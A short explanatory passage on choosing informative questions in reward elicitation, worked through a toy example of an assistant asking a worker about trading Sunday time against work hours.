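The choice of question also matters. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* uses the minimax solution to decide what to ask next, and finds that an agent can often choose well even when much of the reward is still uncertain. Asking the worker to compare four hours with five would be useless, because she prefers four under both explanations. It would be much better to ask her to compare a free Sunday with 1.5 hours of work. Under the exponential choice rule, her answer would be right about 90% of the time, which would save her about 0.37 per Sunday, or 19 over a year.

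She also needs to know what has changed. The assistant could tell her that her manager no longer checks who answers messages on Sundays, and ask whether she still wants time for work. It should give her reply less weight if she thinks her employer will see it.
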